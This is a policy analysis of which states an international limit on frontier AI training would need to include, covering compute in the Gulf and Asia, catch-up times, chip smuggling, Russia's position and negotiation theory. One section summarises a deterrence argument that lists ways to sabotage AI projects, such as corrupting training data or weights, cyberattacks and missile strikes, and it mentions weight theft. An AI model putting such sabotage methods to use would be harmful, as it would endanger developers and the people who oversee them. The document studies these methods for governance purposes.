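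Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are competing for computing work that American companies may move abroad, according to AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, published in September 2026. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts the largest sites planned outside the United States, Europe and China at almost 24 gigawatts in total, more than the 21 gigawatts it projects for all of Europe in 2031. Even with chips no more efficient than the H100, 24 gigawatts would run about 17 million of them, roughly the entire world stock in Stanford's count. Developers will not build every site they announce, but a fraction of this capacity would still be enough for many runs of 10^26 FLOP.

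Southeast Asia matters because Chinese companies rent American chips there. CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) lists Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand as the countries facing tighter American restrictions for this reason. Chinese developers have therefore been using some of the capacity that puts these four countries on the list of 21.

A willing host may also know very little about its own data centres. CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the authorities were struggling to enforce the new rules because they lacked proper records of who buys chips. Malaysia asked Washington for the companies' names. If Malaysia joined an agreement and promised to report every large cluster, it could still miss some, so it would first need sales records from the supplier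 states.

Liu and Turobov warn that a government does not necessarily control the companies headquartered in its country or the operations located there. Vietnamese firms supply one of the 137 products and services in their study, while four are supplied from Vietnam, some by foreign-owned operations. Even a government that owns no part of a data centre controls the land, the power supply and the police, and could seize the chips in a crisis. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* argues that AI data centres may also become targets for adversaries who want to harm a rival.

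Whether a host country must take part depends largely on who owns the chips. If an American company owns them, the US government can order it to obey the limit, and the host's main duties would be to admit inspectors and not interfere with the hardware. If the chips belong to local companies, or to foreign companies whose governments have not joined, the host may be the only state able to stop a prohibited run. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia therefore become more important as they acquire their own chips.

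### The catch-up rule

A state that can train a model past a compute limit may still be unable to build dangerous AI. Switzerland, for example, used more than 10^24 FLOP to train a model that was not close to the frontier. Leaving Switzerland out of an agreement would defeat it only if the country could catch up while the agreement was still in force.

The rule for builders is therefore that a state is necessary if its catch-up time is shorter than the agreement is meant to last. A simple model shows what determines that time. Suppose the leaders stopped at a model that took 10^26 FLOP, and another state can manage only 10^24, a hundredfold gap. Better algorithms reduce the compute required by some factor each year, and new chips raise the compute available by another. The gap closes at the product of the two:

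catch-up time in years = log(gap) ÷ log(yearly gain from algorithms × yearly gain from chips)

The MIRI draft's threefold yearly gain from algorithms is at the low end of the estimates *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites, which run up to sixtyfold.

| Conditions for a state with a hundredfold gap | Catch-up time |
|---|---|
| Algorithms improve threefold a year, no new chips | about 4 years |
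| Algorithms improve threefold, compute grows 2.5-fold | a little over 2 years |
| Algorithms improve sixtyfold, no new chips | about 1 year |
| Research restrictions hold algorithmic gains to 1.3-fold, no new chips | about 18 years |

The last case uses an invented figure for how well a research ban might work, but it shows why the MIRI drafters want one. In this example, denying chips to outsiders roughly doubles the time they need to catch up. Slowing algorithmic progress as well could add more than a decade, and most of the 21 states would then no longer need to take part as potential builders in an agreement of ordinary duration.

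France is the obvious next candidate after the United States and China. If Mistral's Large 4 took about 10^25 FLOP, the gap would be tenfold, and Mistral would close it in about two years without new chips if algorithms improved threefold a year. This matches the "couple of years" that Scher and colleagues estimated for the next actor after China. A six-month pause could leave France out, but a halt lasting decades, which the MIRI draft contemplates, would have to include it.

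The model leaves out skill, organisation and the time needed to build a data centre, all of which slow a newcomer down. It also estimates only the time needed to reach the old frontier, and a state that got there might be years from superintelligence or quite close. Because the range for algorithms is so wide, negotiators should include states whose estimated catch-up time is somewhat longer than the agreement would last.

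### Why the list grows

Catch-up times tend to shorten, partly because of hardware and partly because developers keep getting more out of the same compute. According to Stanford HAI, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, thanks to more careful selection of training data. Techniques like this spread through publications and through researchers who change jobs, and a chip embargo affects neither.

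Smuggling also weakens embargoes. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of the country's AI compute. The median would be enough for six clusters, each large enough to train a 10^26 FLOP model in a month. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Such gaps can have innocent causes, though this one is large. Smuggled chips are a particular problem for an agreement because, as Barnett notes, they often leave no sales records for inspectors to follow.

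Renting chips abroad, as Abu Dhabi did for Falcon 180B, is simpler than smuggling because no hardware has to cross a border. Buyers who cannot get the best chips may also use larger numbers of weaker ones, according to research quoted in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). This wastes electricity, but a government in a hurry might accept that.

Open-weight models shorten catch-up time the most, because they let a state skip the original training run. Anyone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro has a model about three months behind the public frontier. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Anyone who has the weights can train the model further for a small fraction of what it cost to make. A hundred H100s, which cost about $3 million, could reach the MIRI draft's limit on further training in 29 days. Stealing a model's weights shortens catch-up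 time in the same way, and other governments may not find out about the theft.

There are good reasons to release model weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* observes that most countries cannot train or host frontier models, and argues that restricting access may undermine the safety it is meant to protect. Open models let those countries study and use AI without depending on a foreign company. They may also reduce demand for national models, and so the number of states that build them. This benefit is strongest while the released models are safe for anyone to have.

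An agreement among a few states that build AI and the main chip suppliers might be enough until a developer releases a model that can do serious harm or carry out AI research by itself. After that, an agreement would need nearly every state that has a data centre. Training such a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but Barnett points out that a cluster of only a few could run it. States with enough hardware to run models, though not to train them, would then matter as much as today's builders, and automated research could help them reduce the compute they need for the next model. Deleting the original would not help, since no government could prove to the others that it had destroyed every copy.

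## Russia: limited computing power, large power to block

Russia has the world's largest nuclear arsenal and very few AI chips. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted about 4,300 warheads available to Russian forces in January 2025, compared with 3,700 for the United States and 600 for China. An agreement to keep software out of launch decisions would make little sense if Russia did not join.

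It is harder to say whether a limit on frontier AI would need Russia's participation. Russia cannot build a frontier model today, and it does not control any chokepoint in the supply chain. But it could shelter developers who want to escape the limit, and it might be able to disrupt other countries' projects by force.

### Chips, models and weapons

Russia has little computing power, and would still have little if it met its official target. The national AI strategy, as amended in 2024, aims for supercomputers with a combined speed of one exaflop (10^18 operations a second) by 2030, up from 0.073 exaflops in 2022. These figures appear to use the same measure as the scientific supercomputer rankings, which is speed at high-precision arithmetic. By that measure, one exaflop is equivalent to about 15,000 H100 chips, less than 0.1% of the world's existing AI hardware.

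The best public figures for company clusters date from 2021, when the search company Yandex unveiled three clusters with nearly 3,800 Nvidia A100 chips between them. Sber, a state-controlled bank, had one with more than 700. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, so together these chips equal roughly 1,400 H100s. That is enough to finish a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about three weeks, so Russia could carry out a run that the MIRI draft would ban. Both companies have disclosed much less about their hardware since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

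Sanctions cut off the legal supply that year. The United States began requiring licences for advanced AI chips, Nvidia closed its Russian business, and TSMC stopped making processors for Russian designers. Russia cannot make replacements itself. Its first home-built lithography machine prints features 350 nanometres wide, a size that leading chipmakers reached in the mid-1990s.

Advanced chips still reach Russia despite the embargo, however. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 of Dell's most advanced AI servers to Russia within five months. If each held eight H100s, the shipments contained about 8,900 chips, with six times the computing power of the 2021 clusters. These chips would need about eleven months to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. US officials said in 2024 that about 90% of Russia's microelectronics imports in 2023 had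 come from China. A chip embargo on Russia may therefore depend more on Chinese customs enforcement than on any agreement Russia signs.

Sber's GigaChat 3 Ultra, published with open weights in November 2025, has 702 billion parameters and uses 36 billion of them for each token. If Sber trained it on 10 to 15 trillion tokens, which is normal for a model its size, the run took between 2 and 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the leaders stopped at 10^26 FLOP, Russia would be behind by a factor of about 40. It would need a little over three years to catch up if algorithms improved threefold a year and it got no new chips, or just under two years if its compute also grew 2.5-fold a year. France would catch up sooner in either case.

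Yandex built YandexGPT 5 Pro, released in 2025, on the published weights of Qwen 2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. As long as Chinese developers keep publishing strong models, the models Russia has trained itself are a poor measure of what its companies can offer.

Vladimir Putin has described Russia's position in AI in two quite different ways. After the Shenzhen summit on 19 November 2026, he said that Russia had a global advantage in AI, according to RT's *Путин заявил о глобальном преимуществе России в сфере искусственного интеллекта* (2026). Neither the chip counts nor the model rankings support that claim. A week later, at Sber's annual AI conference in Moscow, he said that giant computing centres were being built around the world and named electricity, power grids and complex components as the bottlenecks in the race. Vesti's *Путин обозначил барьеры для развития ИИ* reports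 that he also proposed extending the national AI strategy to 2036.

Russia's military use of AI needs far less hardware than large training runs do. Ukraine's military intelligence service reported in 2025 that the V2U, a Russian attack drone, can search for targets by itself. The drone carries a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer sold for robots. Limits on large training runs would not affect a weapon like this.

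Two of Russia's nuclear systems would complicate a promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control. Soviet engineers built the Perimeter system in the 1980s so that a launch order could still go out after an attack had killed the leadership, though by most accounts a small crew of officers would make the final decision. Poseidon, which Putin said Russia tested in October 2025, is a nuclear-armed torpedo designed to cross an ocean without a crew. A promise that a human will decide on nuclear use could require only that an officer launch Poseidon, or also that someone be able to call it back.

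### What Russia asks for

Russian officials say more about access to AI than about limits on it. In July 2026 the digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China promotes and more than 25 countries back. The Russian state media article *Russia and China Move to Shape a Fairer Global AI Order* (Sputnik, 2026) describes the shared aim as equal access and technological sovereignty, in place of control by a few Western governments and companies.

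Putin took the same position at the November conference. RT's *Путин* (2026) reports that he said Russia would keep betting on sovereign foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that it develops itself. According to headlines in Vedomosti's *Что сказал Путин о стратегии развития ИИ, суверенных моделях и запретах* (2026), he also said that Russia must not be in a position where others can cut it off from AI, and that it should protect critical infrastructure from AI incidents.

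Russia's concern about infrastructure would fit easily into an exchange of incident warnings. Its demand for access conflicts with any halt based on MIRI's draft, which is meant to hold back outsiders mainly by denying them chips. Putin has in effect said that Russia must avoid being shut out in this way. Russia might still join a halt if every party gave up the same thing, but it would probably want a guaranteed supply of chips for permitted uses.

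It is less clear how much Putin thinks is at stake. He used to say that whoever monopolized AI would rule the world. At the conference he said that even the newest models do not guarantee superiority, and that people and autonomous systems have to work together, according to RBC's *Путин пересмотрел свои слова о «властелине мира» в сфере ИИ* (2026). He may have changed his mind, or he may be saying this only because Russia has no frontier model. If he means it, he has less reason to attack a rival's project, but also less reason to accept limits on his own.

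Outside assessments of AI rules often leave Russia out. Stanford University's AI100 project, which published its first general report in five years on 10 November, concluded that rules on AI risk are possible only if the United States and China cooperate. Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026) reports that the project was pessimistic about such cooperation because both countries treat AI as a contest they must win. Even if cooperation between the two is necessary, it might not be enough, mainly because of Russia's arsenal.

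### Whether sabotage gives Russia a veto

A state can hold up a treaty by refusing to sign it, and it can also sabotage AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that sabotage already restrains the leading powers.

They argue that other states might not survive if a rival built a superintelligence and lost control of it. If the rival kept control, it could dominate them, for example by finding their hidden missile submarines or building defences that stop their missiles. Either way, other governments would have a reason to stop the project before it was finished.

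The next step is that AI projects are easy to damage and hard to protect. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe a ladder of measures:

- spying on the developer's staff and internal messages
- secretly corrupting training data or model weights, through insiders or hackers
- openly attacking a data centre's cooling or power supply with cyber weapons
- striking the data centre with missiles
- threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI

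Moving a data centre underground would protect it from some of this, but not from hackers or disloyal employees. Construction would also take three to five times as long, and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars.

A government that understood this would not try for a monopoly, because it would expect to lose its project before completion. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. To keep it stable, they want rivals to make clear how they would respond to particular acts, build data centres away from cities, and accept inspections that can distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary consumer service.

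Their examples involve the United States and China, but their rule is broader. A state can expect to lose its project "if *any* rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk." Read literally, this gives Russia a veto, and perhaps Israel and North Korea too. The most frightened government with competent hackers would decide how far other states could take their AI projects.

Russia has some of what it would need to sabotage another state's AI projects. In 2020 its foreign intelligence service broke into the networks of US government agencies through an update to widely used network management software from SolarWinds, and in late 2023 it began reading the email of senior Microsoft executives. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that above-ground data centres have no defence against hypersonic missiles, which Russia fields.

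The threat is weaker than a veto in several ways. A government risks almost nothing by voting no in a treaty body, while a missile strike on a data centre in Texas would be an attack on the United States. To order one, Russian leaders would have to believe that the AI project was more dangerous than the American response. Cyber sabotage is much safer for them, but it mostly delays the project. An American developer that lost one cluster could restore a saved copy of the model and continue on another, and the United States has by far the largest stock of chips.

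Secrecy also weakens the threat. If a training run fails for no visible reason, its owner won't learn from the failure that Russia objects, and may simply fix the fault and start again. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge, yet they value cyberattacks that leave few traces. A government can make its general readiness known and keep each operation secret, but the target would then struggle to work out which project had prompted the attack.

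Russia could therefore probably delay a project and make it more expensive, but it might not be able to stop it. Because this power applies only to building, Russia could not use it to block a halt. The power would matter most for a joint US-Chinese superintelligence project, and anyone proposing one should plan to let Russia inspect it, whether or not Russia gets a vote.

### The case for including Russia

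Russia's nuclear arsenal may matter more as protection for AI development on its own territory than as a threat to development elsewhere. If a coalition halted frontier training and then found a prohibited cluster in Malaysia, it could threaten sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, a military strike. A strike on a cluster in Siberia would risk nuclear war, so the coalition would be left with chip controls, economic pressure and covert sabotage against a country that has already been under heavy sanctions for years.

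Russia could also attract a developer trying to evade a halt agreed by the United States and China. It has abundant gas, a cold climate and plenty of land, and in November Putin proposed a public-private scheme to build data centres faster. It lacks chips, so a foreign developer would have to bring them. A halt would leave some researchers out of work, and a government that wanted to catch up could hire them. If Russia joined the agreement, inspectors would have a legal right to visit, though membership alone would not prevent any of this.

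Another reason to include Russia is that Chinese leaders may hesitate to accept limits on military AI that do not bind a nuclear-armed neighbour with seven times as many warheads. They already reason this way about nuclear weapons. According to The Korea Times, China has consistently rejected three-way talks on reducing arsenals because its own is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. This concern is weaker for frontier models, because China is far ahead of Russia and would give up little security by stopping first.

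American officials might want Russia to join an agreement so as to stop Chinese companies from training models there. Chinese companies now rent data centres in Southeast Asia. If the agreement opened those data centres to inspectors, Russia would be one of the few places left with both the land to build others and a government willing to refuse access.

### The case against

The simplest objection to requiring Russia's participation is that it has too little hardware for its absence to matter much at first. If the United States, China and the chip suppliers all kept their promises, Russia could not buy enough advanced chips to build a frontier cluster and would have to rely on smugglers and the chips it already has. A short pause would end before Russia caught up. Its absence would matter more if a halt were meant to last ten years or left strong open models in circulation.

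Because of the war in Ukraine, an agreement that made Russia a founding member could lose some of the goodwill it needs from France and the Netherlands. Both countries have backed Ukraine throughout the war, and both matter more to a long halt than Russia does. In an early sign of this problem, the Shenzhen summit raised new questions among American allies about Trump's closeness to Xi and Putin, according to The Korea Times.

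Moscow also has a record of breaking its promises. The Soviet Union was one of the three official custodians of the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, but it then ran a vast secret programme to make them, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. In 1994 Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders in return for Ukraine giving up the nuclear weapons on its soil, but it seized Crimea in 2014. The United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile, which Russia denied. The last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear arsenals expired in February 2026.

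The United States has also withdrawn from agreements. It left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002 and the Open Skies Treaty on observation flights in 2020, a year before Russia did. But leaving a treaty openly does less damage to verification than secretly violating it while still a member. The biological weapons treaty had no inspectors, so the Soviet programme supports the case for verification at least as much as the case for excluding Russia. Large clusters of chips are also easier to find than a laboratory growing anthrax.

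The last objection is that Russia would trade its consent for something unrelated, such as relief from sanctions or American pressure on Ukraine. One paragraph of the Shenzhen declaration upholds the immunity of state officials and warns the International Criminal Court not to abuse its jurisdiction. The court has had an arrest warrant out for Putin since 2023. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, told Reuters that Putin had won an "escape from pariah status" from the summit.

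The other two countries gave up little by agreeing to that paragraph, since none of the three belongs to the court and the Trump administration had already sanctioned some of its officials. The paragraph shows that a summit about peace and nuclear risk could also take up Putin's legal troubles, but not that he could have won a concession the other two disliked.

It seems best to start limiting frontier AI without waiting for Russia, cut off its supply of chips with China's help, and let it join later. These steps don't help with nuclear launch, because only Russia can keep its command system under human control. The attempt to include Russia in a text on that subject took place in Shenzhen.

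### The Shenzhen declaration

On 11 November 2026 the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, cited anonymous sources in reporting that American, Chinese and Russian officials were trying to agree on a position about AI in nuclear arsenals before their leaders met. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026), negotiators had narrowed the agenda to subjects on which agreement looked possible. They had largely dropped Ukraine and the denuclearisation of Korea, because China wanted Russia and the United States to deal with Ukraine directly and saw Korean denuclearisation as a matter between Washington and Pyongyang.

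The main remaining topic was the role of AI in nuclear command and control. According to the same report, as relayed in Sputnik's *媒体：中俄美试图就核领域使用AI问题达成协议* (2026), the officials had also discussed a joint statement against nuclear war. The sources added that China saw progress on nuclear and strategic questions as a way to stabilize its overall relationship with the United States.

There were already signs of disagreement about how far to go. Kommersant's *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026) reports that Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said Russia was ready to discuss nuclear disarmament but that China opposed putting it on the agenda. Peskov had an interest in making Russia look willing, but his account fits China's long-standing position.

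The three leaders met on 19 November and released a declaration of four short points, which Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) prints in full. Three points concern the United Nations, fuel supplies and international courts. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The declaration does not mention AI.

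The summit produced the statement against nuclear war but not the one on AI, though the newspaper's sources had described both. The nuclear statement was the easier of the two. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had agreed on the same sentence in 1985, as Croucher points out, and all five permanent members of the Security Council had repeated it in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. Putin acknowledged after the summit that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it.

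Putin told reporters that the three leaders had discussed both the opportunities and the threats AI creates, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Путин рассказал, что обсуждалось на трехсторонней встрече в Шэньчжэне* (2026). A week later he said that cooperation on using AI had been a focus of the wider Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, as Prime's *Путин рассказал, что на саммите АТЭС обсуждалось сотрудничество в области ИИ* (2026) reports. Still, the three leaders left AI out of their text. They also left out Ukraine, which Trump and Putin both raised at the meeting, by Croucher's account.

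Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and agreed that humans, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* describes this as the first such agreement between the two countries. China had reportedly resisted nuclear arms talks of any kind for months beforehand. The United States had adopted the same rule in a national security memorandum the month before, so the new element was China's willingness to state it publicly.

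| | Lima, 2024 | Shenzhen, two leaders | Shenzhen, three leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who met | Biden and Xi | Trump and Xi | Trump, Xi and Putin |
| Form | Matching public statements | Spoken understanding, known from Bessent's account | Written declaration |
| What it covers on AI | Humans decide on nuclear use | Humans take part in major military operations | Nothing |

The comparison with Lima is weak evidence that adding Russia kept AI out of the agreement, because the American president had also changed. Trump's government opposes global rules on AI and voted against the UN resolution on AI in nuclear command. A meeting between Trump and Xi alone might not have produced a written statement either.

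The two meetings in Shenzhen make a better comparison, since Trump and Xi attended both on the same day. Bessent says they reached an understanding about human involvement in military decisions when they met without Putin, and the text they issued with Putin contained nothing similar. But Trump and Xi did not put their own understanding in writing either, and leaders will say things in private that they would not write down. They may also have seen no need to repeat in a three-way text what they had just settled.

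China could have been the reluctant party. It has always resisted three-way nuclear talks and might have seen a sentence on nuclear command as the start of them. Relations with Washington were also strained. Trump arrived amid a scandal over Nvidia and new American chip curbs (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*). But Xi was then pressing for cooperation on AI, and China had accepted the principle of human control in Lima.

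Russia had its own reasons to oppose the UN resolution in 2025. As of that year, it was the only permanent member of the Security Council that had not publicly pledged to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. The United States, Britain and France made that pledge in 2022, and China joined them in Lima. Russia argued that the nuclear powers should first discuss the matter among themselves. Three of them had the chance to do so in Shenzhen, but Russia still had not made the pledge afterwards.

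No public evidence shows who removed AI from the text, or whether a draft ever included it. Peskov said the three governments were exchanging views on an agenda, according to Sputnik, but only the South China Morning Post's anonymous sources said that AI was on it. Given its position before the summit, Russia could plausibly have kept AI out, but what is known about the United States and China would explain the omission nearly as well. A few weeks of preparation may also have been too little time for three governments to agree on anything new.

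The promised dialogue on nuclear risks would be a fairer test of whether Russia's presence blocks agreement. Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, said that officials from the three countries would keep coordinating after the summit. There, the United States and China could propose the exact sentence from Lima, which both have already accepted. If Russia alone refused, the case that its presence blocks agreement would be much stronger than it is now. If Washington or Beijing declined to propose it, Russia would not be the main obstacle.

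## Why agreement is harder to reach with more parties

A dispute between any two states can hold up a deal, and a group of n states contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Adding a third leader to the summit of Trump, Xi and Putin raised the number of pairs from one at the previous meeting to three. The nine nuclear-armed states form 36 pairs, and the 128 members of the convention under which the UN discusses autonomous weapons form 8,128.

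Unanimity becomes less likely as a group grows. If each state has a 90% chance of accepting a draft, independently of the others, the chance that all of them accept it is 81% for two states, 59% for five, and 12% for twenty.

Governments don't decide independently. Allies tend to agree, and a frightening AI incident could persuade many governments at once, so unanimity is more likely than the calculation suggests. If the twenty states belonged to four blocs whose members always voted together, the chance of unanimity would be 66%. But a state that knows the others need its vote may reject a draft it could live with, hoping for a better one, so the 90% may be too high.

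Miller and Vanberg (2014), in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, tested how group size affects agreement by having 101 students at Oxford divide sums of money in groups of three or seven. Each group voted on a proposal from a randomly chosen member, and if it failed, the money shrank by half. Under majority rule, 88% of first proposals passed in groups of three and 75% in groups of seven. Under unanimity, the rates were 74% and 67%.

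That last drop is much smaller than it would be if members voted independently. If proposers always backed their own proposals, the 74% means that each of the other two members accepted about 86% of the time. Six people voting independently at that rate would all accept only 41% of the time. But governments probably find agreement harder than these groups did. The participants could settle on equal shares, and they lost half the money if they waited, whereas a government negotiating over AI may expect to gain by waiting.

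Trade talks provide evidence from real governments. Moser and Rose (2012), in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, studied 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009, which took 28 months to negotiate on average. They estimated that doubling the number of countries cut the chance of finishing in any given month by about a third, and that including countries from more than one region cut it by half. An AI agreement that included the United States, China and the main chip suppliers would face both difficulties.

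Global trade rounds have also become longer. The first, in 1947, had 23 participants and took six months, while the Uruguay Round had 123 and took more than seven and a half years. At the Uruguay Round's pace, AI negotiations that began now would end in 2034. The number of participants is only part of the explanation, because later rounds covered far more than tariffs. Larger rounds have also sometimes finished sooner than smaller ones. In 1950–51, 38 countries finished a round in seven months, while a decade later 26 countries took 22 months.

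### The least willing state

The political scientist George Tsebelis calls any person or body whose agreement is required for a change a veto player. In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, Tsebelis (1995) argued that change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows and as their preferences move further apart. His theory explains why some additions to a group matter much more than others. It was about national politics, but it also fits states negotiating under a consensus rule.

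Suppose limits on AI lie along a line, where 0 is the status quo of no limit and higher numbers are stricter. Each state has an ideal point and prefers whichever option is closer to it. A state whose ideal is 3 will accept anything between 0 and 6, because 6 is as far from its ideal as 0 is. In general, a state whose ideal is x will accept anything between 0 and 2x.

Two states with ideals of 3 and 4 could agree on any limit between 0 and 6. If a third state with an ideal of 1 joins, the range shrinks to between 0 and 2. If the third state's ideal is 3.5 instead, the range stays between 0 and 6, because that state would accept anything up to 7. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, calls such a player "absorbed". Adding ten more states with ideals of 3 or above would not change the range either, but a single state that wanted no limit would rule out every agreement.

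The parties' preferences therefore matter more than their number, and the preference of the least willing state with a veto matters most. In late 2026 that state may well have been the United States, given Trump's opposition to global rules. If so, France or South Korea could join the talks without narrowing the range of limits everyone could accept, and talks between the United States and China alone would still be difficult.

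The European Union's experience suggests that vetoes delay agreement more than the number of members does. Its governments usually decided unanimously until the Single European Act of 1987 introduced voting by qualified majority. According to Tsebelis, they then passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market within five years. They also badly wanted a single market by then, so the new voting rule was not the only cause.

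An AI agreement would have to settle several issues, including how strict the limits are, what inspectors may see and who can buy chips. A state with moderate views on the limits could have extreme views on inspections. Tsebelis shows that, even with several issues, a new party can be absorbed, meaning that it makes agreement no harder, but only if its preferred outcome lies within the area spanned by those of the existing parties. Fewer newcomers are likely to meet this condition as the number of issues grows.

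Counting states also leaves out domestic veto players. An American president needs two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, so even an agreement between the United States and China might need the consent of at least three players.

### Holding out, linking and bluffing

In the example above, each state judges a draft on its merits. The state at 3.5 might instead notice that the others need its signature and refuse to sign until they compensate it. Suppose an agreement is worth 100 in total to its members, and each necessary state demands 30, which it thinks the others can meet. Three such demands add up to 90, but four add up to 120, more than the agreement is worth.

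A unanimity rule rewards tough negotiating. Miller and Vanberg explain that a tough negotiator must be given a larger share when everyone's consent is required, but under majority rule, the others can leave that person out. They cite an experiment by John Kagel and colleagues (2010) in which a player with a veto received a larger share and groups took longer to agree. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining* (2013), Miller and Vanberg found that individuals rejected offers more often under unanimity than under majority rule.

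Taiwan and the Netherlands could hold out in the same way, because nobody can soon replace what they supply, whereas a country with one data centre among hundreds could not. If the United States and China published a long list of states they considered necessary, they would encourage every state on it to demand more in return for joining. But a state that is itself afraid of what AI might do can hold out only so far, because it would also suffer if the talks failed.

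A state may agree in return for something unrelated to AI. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, point out that two states can both gain from combining issues if each cares more about a different one. For example, rich countries have often secured poorer countries' help on the environment by adding development and technology to the deal.

The same geometry shows how linking issues can make an agreement possible. Suppose the states with ideals of 3 and 4 don't want to guarantee anyone a supply of chips, and a third government wants no AI limits and three units of guaranteed chips. The third government would reject any limit offered alone. But it would accept a package of 1.5 units of limits and 1.5 units of guaranteed chips, because the package is about 2.1 units from its ideal and the status quo is 3 units away. The first two states would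 also prefer the package to the status quo.

However, Koremenos and colleagues note that linking issues can lengthen bargaining, create more opportunities to hold up a deal, and cause failure on one issue to bring down the others. The US-China talks already link AI to trade, so a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the exchange on AI. Additional states would bring their own disputes. Russia's participation would raise the question of Ukraine, and Taiwan's would raise that of its status, which Beijing may care about more than any limit on AI.

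Governments also have reasons to hide how much they would accept. If the state whose ideal is 4 writes the draft and knows the other state's ideal is 3, it will propose 4, and the other will accept. But if the other state pretends that its ideal is 1.5, it will appear unwilling to accept anything above 3, so the drafter will propose 3, which is the other state's true ideal.

The drafter cannot easily distinguish this bluff from real reluctance. If the drafter insists on 4 and the other state's ideal really is 1.5, the talks fail even though both would have accepted 3. With twenty states, the drafter must estimate how far each one will compromise, and under a consensus rule one bad mistake is enough to make the talks fail. AI makes the estimates harder because outsiders can't see a laboratory's unreleased models. A government that expects its developers to pull ahead soon will want a looser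 limit and won't want to explain why.

Koremenos and colleagues cite James Fearon's argument that states bargain harder over terms that will bind them for longer. If he is right, a halt meant to last decades would be harder to agree on than a short one. A series of shorter agreements would lower the stakes of each negotiation, but renegotiation becomes harder as parties are added. Commodity agreements among forty or so countries come up for renegotiation much less often than monetary agreements among the G7. A limit on training compute would need frequent revision as algorithms improve, so it could fall out of date if it had many parties.

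### How large negotiations manage

Large agreements do exist, including the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. One way diplomats make large numbers of parties manageable is to negotiate in blocs. Twenty states form 190 pairs, but if they join four blocs, the four spokespeople form only six pairs. Much of the bargaining then takes place inside the blocs, and a spokesperson who has won agreement on a position may be unable to change it without negotiating within the bloc again.

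Another method is a single negotiating text. A chair writes one draft, collects objections from every delegation, and revises it until nobody can suggest a change that the others would accept. With 128 states, the chair needs 128 conversations, compared with 8,128 if every pair negotiated separately. American mediators used this method with Egypt and Israel at Camp David in 1978. The UN conference on the law of the sea used it from 1975 but did not adopt its convention until 1982.

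Koremenos and colleagues expected states to centralise their bargaining more as more of them took part, for the same reason. Centralisation gives the chair considerable power over what the draft includes. But no chair can satisfy a government that prefers no agreement. This problem also weakened November's talks on autonomous weapons.

States that gain from an agreement can also compensate those that would lose by it. The non-proliferation treaty offered peaceful nuclear technology to countries that gave up nuclear weapons. Ronald Mitchell and Patricia Keilbach studied environmental agreements in cases where some states pollute and others suffer. Polluters won't join an institution that relies on punishing them, so victims have to offer rewards unless they are strong enough to threaten sanctions.

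The United States and China would be strong enough to threaten states that stay out of an agreement, as the MIRI draft does with its plan to deny them chips. They would still have good reason to pay the Netherlands and Taiwan, whose willing help in tracking chips would be worth more than grudging compliance. But paying one state encourages others to hold out for payment too. States would gain less by delaying if a payment formula were published in advance, with the same terms for every state in a similar position.

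### When a rival's gain looks like a loss

Having more parties can also make agreement easier. A government may refuse a beneficial deal because a rival would gain more from it, which scholars call a concern about relative gains. *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal, 1991) found that this concern impedes cooperation between two states but matters much less when more states are involved.

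Suppose a deal gives state A three units of benefit and state B five. If they are the only two states, A falls two units behind B and may refuse. If there are also eight states that gain nothing from the deal, the nine states other than A gain an average of 5/9 of a unit, so A comes out almost two and a half units ahead of that average. If A refuses, B can make the same deal with another state.

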